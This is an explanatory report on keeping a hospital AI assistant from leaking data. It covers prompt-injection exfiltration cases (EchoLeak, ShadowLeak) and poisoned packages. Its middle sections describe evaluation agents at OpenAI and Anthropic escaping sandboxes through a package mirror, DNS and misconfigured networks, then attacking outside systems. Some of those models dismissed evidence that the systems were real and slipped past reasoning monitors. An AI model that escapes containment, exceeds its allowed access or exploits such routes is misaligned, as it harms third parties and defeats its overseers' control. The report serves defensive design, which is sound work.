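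Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before anyone published the details. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here refers to the product, since Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

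The same paper describes a related flaw called ShadowLeak. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, when connected to a Gmail account, could follow hidden instructions in an email, collect private data from the inbox and send it to an attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's computers, so it might not appear in any log the customer kept. A hospital that connects its mailboxes to a hosted agent therefore can't rely on its own egress proxy to detect such a leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of victims.

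### Downloads that stole keys

LiteLLM is a popular package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. These versions searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted what they found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that this official-looking address did not belong to the company.

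The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its code without pinning it to an exact version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that a compromised version of Trivy ran in the same environment as LiteLLM's other build steps, where it could read the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, have since begun to separate these steps and replace the passwords with short-lived ones.

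A bug in the malware led to its discovery. One version included a file that ran the malicious code without anyone opening LiteLLM. Integrity360 reports that on a machine at the company FutureSearch, the code started so many copies of itself that the machine crashed. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used stolen accounts to close it.

The accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, which would mean until about 11:20. Integrity360 says FutureSearch made its discovery at 11:48 and PyPI blocked the package at 13:38, nearly three hours after the first malicious version appeared. LiteLLM advises treating any unpinned installation up to 16:00 as suspect, and a hospital would be wise to use that longer period.

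LiteLLM has not said how many people installed the malicious versions. Some may not have known they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically. People who used the company's official Docker image were safe because its dependencies were pinned.

Blocking outside connections would have stopped the theft even after the package was installed. A strict allowlist would also have stopped it, because LiteLLM did not need to contact the address where the data was sent. A looser rule that permitted any address containing "litellm" would have let the data out. An offline mirror would probably have kept the package out, unless staff had copied it in that day. If the package had reached the closed network, the malicious code would still have run and could have damaged files there.

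Six weeks later, a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the list of popular downloads on Hugging Face, with a description almost identical to the original's. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that its loader.py file downloaded and ran a program that steals credentials from Windows computers. The name would have appealed to engineers who want to protect patient data.

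The malicious Hugging Face repository showed more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the figures were almost certainly inflated to make it look trustworthy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The number of victims is unknown, and downloading the repository did no harm unless the user also ran one of its files. The harmful program was not in the repository, and loader.py had to fetch it over the network, so on a machine with no outside connection loader.py would have had nothing to run.

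OpenAI reported in 2026 that an attack through TanStack, a family of npm packages, had affected the keys it uses to sign its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android applications. OpenAI replaced the keys and found no malware signed with its certificates. Staff often check a signature before they copy software into an isolated system, and an attacker with a stolen key could make a malicious program pass that check.

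### What the numbers count

These cases show that each path works outside a laboratory, though only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. We can't tell from them how often attackers use these paths, because nobody knows how many incidents go unnoticed. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a computer, and a more careful programmer might have kept it hidden for weeks. SesameOp's operators had been inside their target for months before Microsoft's team arrived.

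The published figures are also hard to compare, and none of them is a count of people who lost data. Google counted organisations that might be affected by the Drift theft, ThaiCERT counted downloads, and Hugging Face displayed a number that the attackers had probably faked. To estimate a hospital's risk, we would need to know how many organisations use each kind of connection without trouble, and the incident reports don't include that.

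Early reports of a breach tend to understate its scope. Salesloft's first notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google first described the theft as a Salesforce problem, then two days later told Drift customers to treat every connected token as compromised. OpenAI took until 19 December to add that the Mixpanel breach had affected some ChatGPT users as well as API customers. Breached companies have a reason to understate the damage, while security companies such as Koi and HiddenLayer sell protection against the threats they report. Logs and code samples are therefore better evidence than either group's estimates.

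### The limits of sealing the assistant

If the hospital had moved its assistant to a closed network like the one at Hokkaido, while its office computers stayed online and staff kept using cloud services for other work, the move would have made a difference in most of the cases but not all.

| Case | Does the closed network stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved chat logs | Yes | OpenAI would have no chats from the assistant |
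| SesameOp | Only on the closed network | Malware on an office computer could still contact OpenAI |
| Mixpanel | Yes, if staff have no OpenAI accounts | OpenAI would have no customer details to pass on |
| Drift | No | The attackers took the data from Salesforce |
| Context.ai and Vercel | No | The stolen token worked from anywhere |
| postmark-mcp | Yes | The assistant could not send outside email at all |
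| EchoLeak | Yes, if the hospital also gives up Copilot | The assistant and the doctors' browsers could not load outside images |
| LiteLLM | It stops the theft | The malicious code could still run inside |
| Fake privacy filter | Only on the closed network | An engineer could still run it on an ordinary laptop |

The Drift and Vercel incidents are the clearest failures and together probably did more damage than the other cases. To prevent a similar theft, the hospital would need to know which outside services hold keys to its accounts, limit what each key can do and cancel those it no longer needs. It can't get that list from its firewall, because the connections run between other companies' data centres.

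## Incidents: isolated test environments at AI laboratories

The Drift and Vercel thefts bypassed the victims' networks. In two other cases from 2026, at OpenAI and Anthropic, the network was supposed to be closed but wasn't. Both happened during tests of how well new models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Laboratories run these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and they switch off the existing safeguards to measure its full ability. Keeping the model away from real targets then depends mostly on isolation.

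### A package service with a way out

OpenAI ran each test in its own container, a sandbox with a command line, Python and other ordinary tools. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, network access depended on the task. OpenAI intended some containers to have no internet access. Others could install software, but only from package mirrors inside OpenAI's network. One mirror ran on Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. For some tasks, OpenAI also supplied web content through a centrally controlled cache.

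OpenAI allowed package installation because it wanted to give agents a usable computer and some tasks needed extra software. With a mirror, containers could install packages without contacting public registries, which reduced direct outside access and made installation more reliable. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

This was a reasonable choice, and the hospital's sealed design also has a mirror. But staff fill the hospital's mirror by hand, while OpenAI's had its own internet connection, which is the extra arrow in the reach calculation.

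Between May and July 2026, agents looking for ways to complete their tasks used the permitted package service to reach the internet, and some then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An agent first tried to get out this way on 8 May and failed, but others had succeeded by 26 May. OpenAI had several chances to notice the activity before connecting it to Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
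|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages through the package service and reaching the internet without permission | Evaluations continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to an evaluation but advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service crashed, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known weak points and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
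| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity | It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first successful misuse and its detection on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It says the leaders in charge of detection didn't realise in early July how much the messages between agents mattered.

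The repair in July also shows the limits of fixing one flaw at a time. OpenAI removed a password that many containers shared and restricted the requests agents could make. But the package service could still reach the internet, and agents found another way through it on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed.

Tasks that nobody could complete made the problem worse. The agent that tried to get out on 8 May needed files stored on Google Drive, which its container couldn't reach. In the cybersecurity test used in July, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Anyone who disconnects an agent should therefore check that it can still do its job offline, or have it stop and report when it can't.

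Training environments with gaps in their isolation can also teach a model to look for such gaps. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model in the incident for probing systems outside its task, and that this behaviour became more common during one of its training runs.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI assumes in its new design that an attacker or a model will sometimes take over a container, a service or a whole cluster of computers. It says some of the changes are finished and others are still under way.

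| Before | After |
|---|---|
| No direct internet access for the affected containers, but a shared service that could reach it | Outbound access narrowed or removed across research clusters, including indirect paths through shared services |
| Web and package access that varied by task | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a cached service where a task needs it |
| Network rules that agents could get around through one service | Two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster |
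| Supporting services that many containers shared | Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced |

The second network layer helps most if it can't fail for the same reason as the first. If each layer has a one-in-100 chance of being open by mistake, and the mistakes are unrelated, both will be open one time in 10,000. But if one administrator account controls both, a single stolen password could open them together. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop containers and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, which addresses part of this risk.

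The cached service needs the most scrutiny. In May, agents used OpenAI's earlier web cache not only to read pages but also to post material to Hugging Face. A service that supplied only pages copied in advance would prevent this, but agents could still send data out through one that fetches pages on demand. OpenAI allows live fetching for lower-risk research only case by case.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate is plausible, but the staff who received the June alert investigated it and let the evaluation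 continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the faster alert.

### An environment that was never offline

Anthropic had the opposite problem. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that existed, while Anthropic and a contractor believed in one that didn't.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for models that had reached the internet from supposedly isolated tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Irregular, a company that evaluates models, had built the test environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions stated that they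 weren't.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total may include many runs with no working connection, so this rate isn't the chance that a connected model will attack somebody. The delay before anyone noticed is more informative. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found the incidents in late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything.

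The search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, along with more connected runs, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search done later. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and a simple connection test before the run could have revealed the fault.

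Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its security teams had been working since April to protect the company's own systems, and its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default as a result. But the teams had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

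Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules:

- Run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model itself, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox.
- Check this configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close human supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.
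- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Write network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes outside its limits.

Under the first rule, a tester who uses Anthropic's hosted model still makes outbound calls, so the arrangement is a very short allowlist rather than zero egress.

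Anthropic thought that telling Claude it had no internet access might have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. In July, the company said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also reasoning in a biased way, dismissing strong evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the most worrying incident because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. A firewall log would be a useful separate check, since it records a connection to a public address regardless of what the model has written about it.

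### The October cut-off

Closing accidental connections didn't address the tests that were meant to have internet access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reports that Claude misused websites, including some run by US government agencies, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents and said they had minimal effects.

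Anthropic nevertheless ended live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cut-off applies until Anthropic is confident it can control its agents. Anthropic also said that its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, was not yet good enough for skills such as web search and computer use, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The company chose a network control because it couldn't yet rely on the model's behaviour.

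A model tested only offline may behave differently once customers connect it to the web, so Anthropic will need realistic substitutes, such as stored copies of websites. The word "live" seems to allow these.

### Is a sandbox enough?

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) treats the OpenAI case mainly as a problem with allowlists. Administrators usually judge each allowlist entry by what data could leave through it. GitLab's researchers argue that they should also ask what the allowed service could reach if a program inside the sandbox took control of it.

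They recommend four measures:

- Block the administrative functions of the package service, which a program that only downloads files never needs.
- Let the service contact only the registries it supplies packages from.
- Watch for unusual traffic. Normal package downloads are short and repetitive, so long connections or bulk uploads should stand out.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted programs can reach as if it faced the internet.

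Limiting the service to known registries would probably have helped OpenAI the most, because it would have blocked the agents from most of the internet even after they took control. Some outside contact would still have been possible, since public registries let anyone upload packages as well as download them.

GitLab says that the agent escaped within an hour. According to OpenAI's later timeline, the main model had trained during a period when agents were already getting out through the same service, so an hour is a poor guide to how long a comparable model would need in an unfamiliar network.

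In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, puts more weight on how people ran the sandbox. Green criticises OpenAI for doing nothing about the May sighting and for rebuilding the package server in July without installing a weeks-old security update. Better allowlists wouldn't have corrected either mistake. Green also reports that in September, two months after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS to contact an outside chatbot. DNS evidently remained a problem even while OpenAI was rebuilding its defences.

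Isolation can still prevent such incidents. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as planned, and this is hard to dispute. But a sandbox protects only if its builders find every route out, keep checking that those routes stay closed and stop the work when an alarm sounds. OpenAI failed at all three, and Anthropic's main failure was not checking that the routes were closed.

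Better-behaved models would reduce the need for isolation but not yet remove it. In a simulation of the most serious Anthropic incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real network could be lower.

### How far this applies to ordinary organisations

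A hospital assistant is unlikely to behave like the agents in these tests. Those agents used some of the strongest models available and were instructed to break into something. They also ran for a long time, across many thousands of attempts, without the usual safeguards.

Those safeguards appear to make a large difference. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it supplies with Codex could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original rate. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, which customers use, would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies tested their safeguards against attacks they already knew about, so these results probably overstate protection against new ones. Anthropic doesn't ask customers of safeguarded models to follow its rules for outside testers.

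A hospital that moves to an open-weight model gains control over where its data goes, but it loses the provider's filters and has to supply its own monitoring. The model may be too weak to find an unknown flaw in a package server, but a human intruder or a malicious package could use the same route. GitLab points out that many companies already run untrusted code behind a short list of permitted services in the systems that automatically build and test their software.

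Anthropic's mistake is probably the more relevant one for most organisations, because it didn't require an exceptional model. The machines were already online, and Claude used only basic techniques against the systems it found. A hospital could make the same mistake if its supplier assumed the hospital's firewall blocked the internet while the hospital assumed the supplier had disconnected the server. Before connecting any patient records, one of them should test whether the server can reach an outside address, including by DNS, and repeat the test after every change to the network.

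## Designs with no outbound calls

Before the hospital can disconnect its assistant, it has to replace everything the assistant receives through the connection. Otherwise somebody will probably reconnect it the first time a software package is missing. The hospital then needs a barrier that blocks outbound calls even if a setting is wrong, a safe way to bring in updates, and tests that would reveal a mistake.

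### Replacing each dependency

| Dependency | Replacement inside the hospital | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Open-weight model on its own server | Most of the strongest models, the provider's safety filters and spare capacity at busy times |
| Analytics service | Local store for logs and measurements | Vendor engineers who can see errors as they happen |
| Web-search plugin | Local index of chosen documents | Anything outside the collection or newer than the last import |
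| Other plugins | Tools that run on hospital machines | Tools whose job is to reach somebody outside |
| Package and weight registry | Offline mirror | New versions and security fixes on the day they appear |

Switching the application from a hosted model to a local one may take little more than a new address, because many local model servers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. But instructions written for one model can work badly with another, so the hospital should rerun its test questions before doctors use the new one. Running the model locally lets the hospital decide when to change it, whereas a provider can retire a hosted model on its own schedule.

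Most telemetry tools can send their data to a collector inside the hospital. If the logs include prompts, the hospital has another store of patient data to protect and eventually delete. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) argues that running a model locally determines only where the computation happens. An assistant can still combine data that should stay separate and keep summaries or inferred facts after the task is over. If a doctor removes a letter filed under the wrong patient, staff also have to remove its entries in the search index, any summary of it and the logged prompts that quote it.

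The search plugin needs the most new work. A local index could answer the apixaban question like this:

1. Staff choose public sources, such as drug labels, national guidelines and research abstracts, and import copies.
2. A program splits the copies into passages. A small local model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
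3. The assistant's query goes through the same small model, and the index returns the closest passages, usually together with keyword matches.
4. The answer shows each source and the date of the copy.

Licences for full articles and the age of the copies are harder problems than storage. If each embedding has 1,024 two-byte numbers, the embeddings for 40 million abstracts take about 82 GB, which fits on one disk. If the hospital imports updates every Monday, a new guideline takes three and a half days on average to arrive, plus the time for checks. The hospital could import drug safety alerts daily, since a late alert could harm a patient.

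A local index also removes the trade-off between privacy and precision in searches. The assistant can include the patient's age and creatinine result in a query because the query stays inside the network.

Plugins can also run without a network. An MCP server on the same machine can exchange messages with the agent through standard input and output. This works well for a dose calculator or a query to the record. However, a plugin that runs locally can still depend on an outside service, as postmark-mcp did. The sealed assistant can draft a referral letter to another clinic, but somebody has to send it from a different system.

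A closed network also needs its own versions of services that people rarely think of as AI dependencies, including a clock, a certificate authority and a DNS server. If the clocks drift too far, encrypted connections inside the hospital fail because certificates appear expired. The DNS server should answer queries for internal names and refuse all others, because forwarding unknown names outside the network reopens a route for data to leave.

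### From a setting to an air gap

Five kinds of barrier can stop the assistant from connecting. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Barrier | What refuses the connection | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Application setting | The application | A changed line, an update or a bug |
| Missing network permission | The operating system | An update that adds the permission, or another application that sends the data |
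| Namespace or container with no network interface | The operating system's kernel | A kernel flaw, administrator rights or a link to a connected program |
| Virtual machine with no route | The virtualisation software and the host's network | A flaw in that software or a change on the host |
| Air gap | The absence of any cable or radio link | A person who connects one or carries data across |

An application setting works only as long as the application follows it. It is still worth using because it stops routine calls that would otherwise fill the firewall log and hide the unusual ones.

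If an Android app doesn't declare the INTERNET permission, the operating system refuses any network connection the app tries to open itself. But Android grants this permission without asking the user, so an update could add it unnoticed. Even without the permission, the app could have a browser open an address that contains the data. According to Android's own description, which the reference site Bayton reproduces, "this permission is not required to send data to the internet", because other applications can send it.

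On Linux, the kernel can place a program in its own *network namespace*, a separate set of network devices, addresses and routes. A new namespace contains only loopback, a virtual device that programs in the same namespace use to communicate. Starting a Docker container with its network set to "none" gives it such a namespace. Every command the agent runs inherits the restriction, so downloads from any outside address fail.

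The order of the set-up matters too. The Debian developer Simon McVittie, posting as smcv (2024), explained that bubblewrap, a small Linux sandboxing program, sets up loopback and then gives up the privileges it needed for that. It starts the program inside only afterwards, so that program starts without those privileges.

A namespace shares its kernel with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an intruder would also have to break the virtualisation software. But a virtual machine with a network card and no default route can still reach other machines on its local network, and an intruder with administrator rights could add a route through any of them that forwards traffic. It is safer to remove the card or attach it to a virtual switch with no outside connection.

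An air gap removes the system's connection to outside networks altogether. Besides the network cable, staff have to check for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a management controller (a small separate computer in the server with its own network port). Data can still leave through removable media, emissions from the hardware, and people.

### Reaching the model without a network

An agent with no network still has to reach its model. InsiderLLM recommends a local socket, which could work as follows in the hospital:

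1. The model server runs in a namespace with only loopback. It listens on a *Unix socket*, which looks like a file, such as `/run/ai/model.sock`. Programs on the same machine can exchange data through this file without a network address.
2. The agent starts in a second namespace, also with only loopback. The folder that contains the socket is visible to it.
3. The agent writes the prompt to the socket and reads the model's text from it.
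4. If the text asks for a command, the command runs in the agent's namespace. The upload that Qwen3.8 attempted in Cohere's test would fail at once, because the namespace has no route to Beijing or anywhere else.

Some agents accept only a web address for the model, so a small relay inside the agent's namespace can listen on loopback and copy the traffic to the socket. If the model runs on a different machine, a second relay outside the namespace can pass the socket's traffic to that machine's address only. The application server stays connected to the hospital network so that doctors can use it, and it passes their questions to the agent through another socket.

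```
agent and tools → model socket  → model server
agent and tools → record socket → record service → record database
agent and tools → search socket → local index
```

This arrangement depends on a behavior of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems. According to the Arch Linux manual for systemd, a service given a private network can still reach sockets stored as files. This is also the main weakness, because every socket file the agent can open extends what it can reach indirectly. On many Linux machines, the service that looks up internet names also listens on a socket file, so an agent that can open it could send data out in DNS lookups despite having no network. Docker's control socket is worse, since a program that can use it could start a new container with full network access.

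The model server also needs its own barrier, because some servers fetch a picture when a prompt contains its web address. If the server had a route out, a sealed agent could send out a patient's number by including it in a picture's address and asking the model to look at the picture.

### Importing software and weights

An offline mirror needs a regular supply of packages, weights and documents. A careful import has eight steps:

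1. *Collection.* On a connected machine with no patient data, staff download exact versions of the software and everything it depends on. The machine should match the operating system and processor type used inside, because many packages differ between them.
2. *Signature checks.* Staff check the publisher's signature and compare each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the published value.
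3. *Malware checks.* A scanner examines the files. Staff also install them in a sandbox with no network and note which connections they attempt.
4. *Format checks.* Staff accept model weights only in formats that can't run code when they load.
5. *Quarantine.* The files wait for a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, and then staff scan them again.
6. *One-way transfer.* The files cross the boundary on a removable drive or through a data diode.
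7. *Staged release.* Staff check the hashes again inside, test the release with invented patients and give it to one ward before the rest of the hospital.
8. *Rollback.* The previous release stays on disk so that staff can return to it.

If a hash is published on the same page as the download, an attacker who controls the site can replace both the file and the hash. A signature is better, but an attacker who steals the signing key can sign malicious files, which is why OpenAI replaced its keys after the TanStack attack.

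The format matters because pickle, the older Python format for weights, can contain instructions that run as the file loads. A safetensors file contains a short description of the model's arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers. Staff can convert a pickle file to safetensors in a sandbox outside. They should also read any Python files and the chat template, a small script that arranges the conversation before the model reads it and could add instructions to every prompt. None of these checks would reveal a backdoor like the one Zhang and Pei trained into ordinary weights, so the barrier around the tools has to work even if the model misbehaves.

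Quarantine gives other people time to discover an attack. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for a few hours at most, so a 14-day wait would have kept them out. But the wait also delays fixes for known flaws by 14 days. The hospital could have a faster path for urgent fixes, with two people approving each one, though an attacker could then try to get malware through that path by disguising it as an urgent fix.

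A data diode is a physical one-way link, typically with a light transmitter on the outside, a receiver on the inside and no fibre going back. Ordinary file transfer doesn't work over it because the receiving computer can't send back confirmation of what has arrived. The sender therefore repeats the data or adds error-correcting codes, and the receiving computer checks the hash. At one gigabit per second, 465 GB of weights take 62 minutes, or about two hours if everything is sent twice. A diode keeps patient data from flowing out along the import path, but the earlier checks still have to catch malicious content.

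Rolling back a model requires more than an old copy of its weights. Embeddings from one model don't work with another, so a new search model needs a new index, and returning to the old model means restoring its index too. The hospital should store the model, its instructions, the serving software and the index as one set, and practise restoring it.

Warnings about bad packages don't reach a closed network automatically. Staff can keep a list outside the network of every package version used inside it, and compare the list each day with published security warnings. The list contains no patient data, but it would help an attacker choose a flaw to exploit, so access to it should be limited.

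### Testing for a way out

A network barrier is easier to test than a model's behavior. Because a model behaves differently from one run to the next, finding a rare outbound request can take hundreds of thousands of calls. A network namespace with no outside interface blocks every direct connection in the same way, so a few attempts on each path are enough, although it is difficult to list all the paths.

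| Test from inside the agent's sandbox | Expected result | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| List the network devices and routes | Loopback only | An interface that somebody added |
| Connect to an outside numerical address over IPv4, the older addressing system | Immediate failure | An open route hidden by broken DNS |
| Do the same over IPv6, the newer system | Immediate failure | Firewall rules that cover only IPv4 |
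| Look up a new random name in a domain the hospital owns | No answer, and no entry in that domain's log outside | A name server that passes lookups outward |
| Send a ping, and a DNS query straight to an outside server | Immediate failure | Rules that cover only web traffic |
| Ask each reachable internal service to fetch an outside address | Refusal | A mirror, model server or other relay with a route out |

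Connections by name and by IP address need separate tests. If DNS is broken, every connection by name fails and the system appears to have no outbound access, but a program that knows an IP address can still connect. The DNS test has to look up a new name each time, because a cached answer would hide that the DNS server normally forwards lookups. The best evidence is the log on the outside server that would receive those lookups, since any data in the name has already left even if no answer comes back.

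How a test connection fails also matters. In an example from Linux Audit, a program with a private network has access only to loopback, so when it tries to ping a nearby device, it gets the error "Network is unreachable". A timeout is less reassuring, because it may mean that a route exists and a firewall is dropping the packets, or only that the test server is switched off. Staff should therefore run the same tests from a machine that is allowed to connect. If those fail too, staff can't conclude anything about the barrier from the tests.

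A separate device at the closed network's boundary should record all outbound traffic while the assistant is working, idle and updating. No packets to outside addresses are expected. This test is simpler than checking a system that is allowed some calls, because nobody has to decrypt a packet or judge whether it is harmless.

The meaning of a clean result still depends on what the testers included in the test. Chung and Badhe describe a hypothetical audit in which a meeting assistant had 48 opportunities to use forbidden data and committed no violations. They would call the result inconclusive unless the auditors had decided in advance what the test would cover and had repeated the test after changes.

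The hospital should repeat its network tests after any change to the kernel, container software, firewall, model or tools. It can automate part of this by having the program that launches the agent first try to reach a test server outside the barrier, and start the agent only if the attempt fails.

### Two configurations that failed silently

In November 2026, InsiderLLM published tests of several ways to cut off an agent's network access on home machines running Ubuntu 24.04. The tester used a stand-in program instead of a real agent. Two plausible configurations failed without warning.

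In one test, systemd started the agent as an ordinary user's service, with settings that should have cut off its network access, but all the traffic went through. One such setting, PrivateNetwork, works for an ordinary user's services only if the kernel lets ordinary users create namespaces, according to the Arch Linux manual. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts these namespaces by default, which may explain why the traffic wasn't blocked. The manual also warns that the setting may be impossible to apply on some systems, and that a service should not rely on it alone.

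The same setting can fail in a safer way. In *systemd*, a bug report to the Debian project, McVittie (2023) described a service with PrivateNetwork that would not start inside a certain kind of container. McVittie understood the manual to mean that systemd should start the service even when it can't isolate it. Starting without isolation might be sensible for a web server, but refusing to start is much better for an agent with patient records, because somebody will notice the failure.

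The other configuration was a firewall rule that accepted traffic from every user except the agent, but the firewall also refused the last packets of every other user's connections. This is probably because the kernel sends some closing packets after a program has finished with a connection, when they no longer belong to any user. The rule doesn't match a packet with no user, so the firewall refuses it by default. A rule that refuses the agent's packets and accepts the rest should avoid the problem.

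Even a correct per-user rule can leave DNS open. If the agent is allowed to contact the local name service, that service forwards the lookup under a different user account, so the rule doesn't apply. A namespace blocks this path as long as the agent also can't access the service's socket file.

A reviewer could easily have approved either configuration file. One attempted connection from the agent's account would have exposed the first fault. The tester had to look at other users' traffic as well to find the second.

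### A psychiatric assistant on a phone

*Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone application that suggests psychiatric diagnoses from a conversation. It is meant for places such as military clinics, where patients may avoid treatment if they fear others will see what they say. Three small open-weight models each propose a diagnosis, and a program on the phone combines their answers by weighted vote. Together the models need about 5.7 GB of memory.

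The paper presents zero egress as part of the architecture, not as an option. The application opens no network connections while the models run and sends no telemetry. But the clinician can choose among three modes in a settings panel. "Private AI" runs on the phone, "Cloud AI" sends the text to a server, and a third mode uses the clinician's own OpenAI key. The application therefore has network access, and the guarantee depends on its behaviour and on the clinician choosing the right mode. This is the weakest barrier in the table. The application labels each answer with the mode that produced it, but the label appears only after a conversation sent to the cloud has left the phone.

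A separate version with only the local mode and no network permission would give much stronger protection on Android. Anyone could check that the permission is absent without trusting the developers. Users would have to get the models with the application, since it could no longer download them.

Some functions are also less useful offline. For example, one suggested request is to summarise the latest guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Without a connection, the models can answer only from their training or from a document the clinician attaches.

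The evidence on performance is thin. In one demonstration, the smallest local option took 7.5 to 8 seconds to show its first words, compared with 2.5 to 3 seconds for the cloud. Bandara and colleagues advise caution about these timings because they took them from a screen recording and did not document the phone. According to the paper's summary, diagnoses are about as accurate as in an earlier server version, but the paper gives no accuracy figures. An example settings panel shows a half-billion-parameter model in use, which is smaller than any of the three models in the paper's design.

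### Android's Private Compute Core

Android runs features that handle very private data, such as captions for sound playing on the phone and suggested replies to messages, in an area called the Private Compute Core. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) explains that Android has isolated these features since Android 12 by giving them no INTERNET permission. A second rule lists the other programs they may exchange data with, which addresses the browser problem described earlier.

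The features still need updates, so Google built a bridge called Private Compute Services. It offers three kinds of connection:

- *Model downloads.* The bridge can fetch models from a list fixed in advance.
- *Private lookups.* The phone retrieves an item from a server's database with an encrypted request, so the server can't tell which item it was.
- *Combined learning.* The phone calculates an update to a shared model from its own data. A cryptographic method adds together the updates from many phones, perhaps thousands, and the server sees only the total.

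The Private Compute Core therefore doesn't have zero egress. Its features have no network access of their own, but results calculated from private data can leave through the bridge. Android's general framework also carries a small amount of performance and stability data. Bayton's list for June 2026 shows that the bridge holds the INTERNET permission, which it needs to connect to the network.

The design makes the privacy claim easier to check. The features are closed source and Google can update them, but the bridge is open source and small enough for outsiders to study. Pixel owners can also turn on developer mode and open a log of the features' network requests, following Google's instructions. The description of an August 2026 release on APKMirror still states that Android prevents the features from having direct network access.

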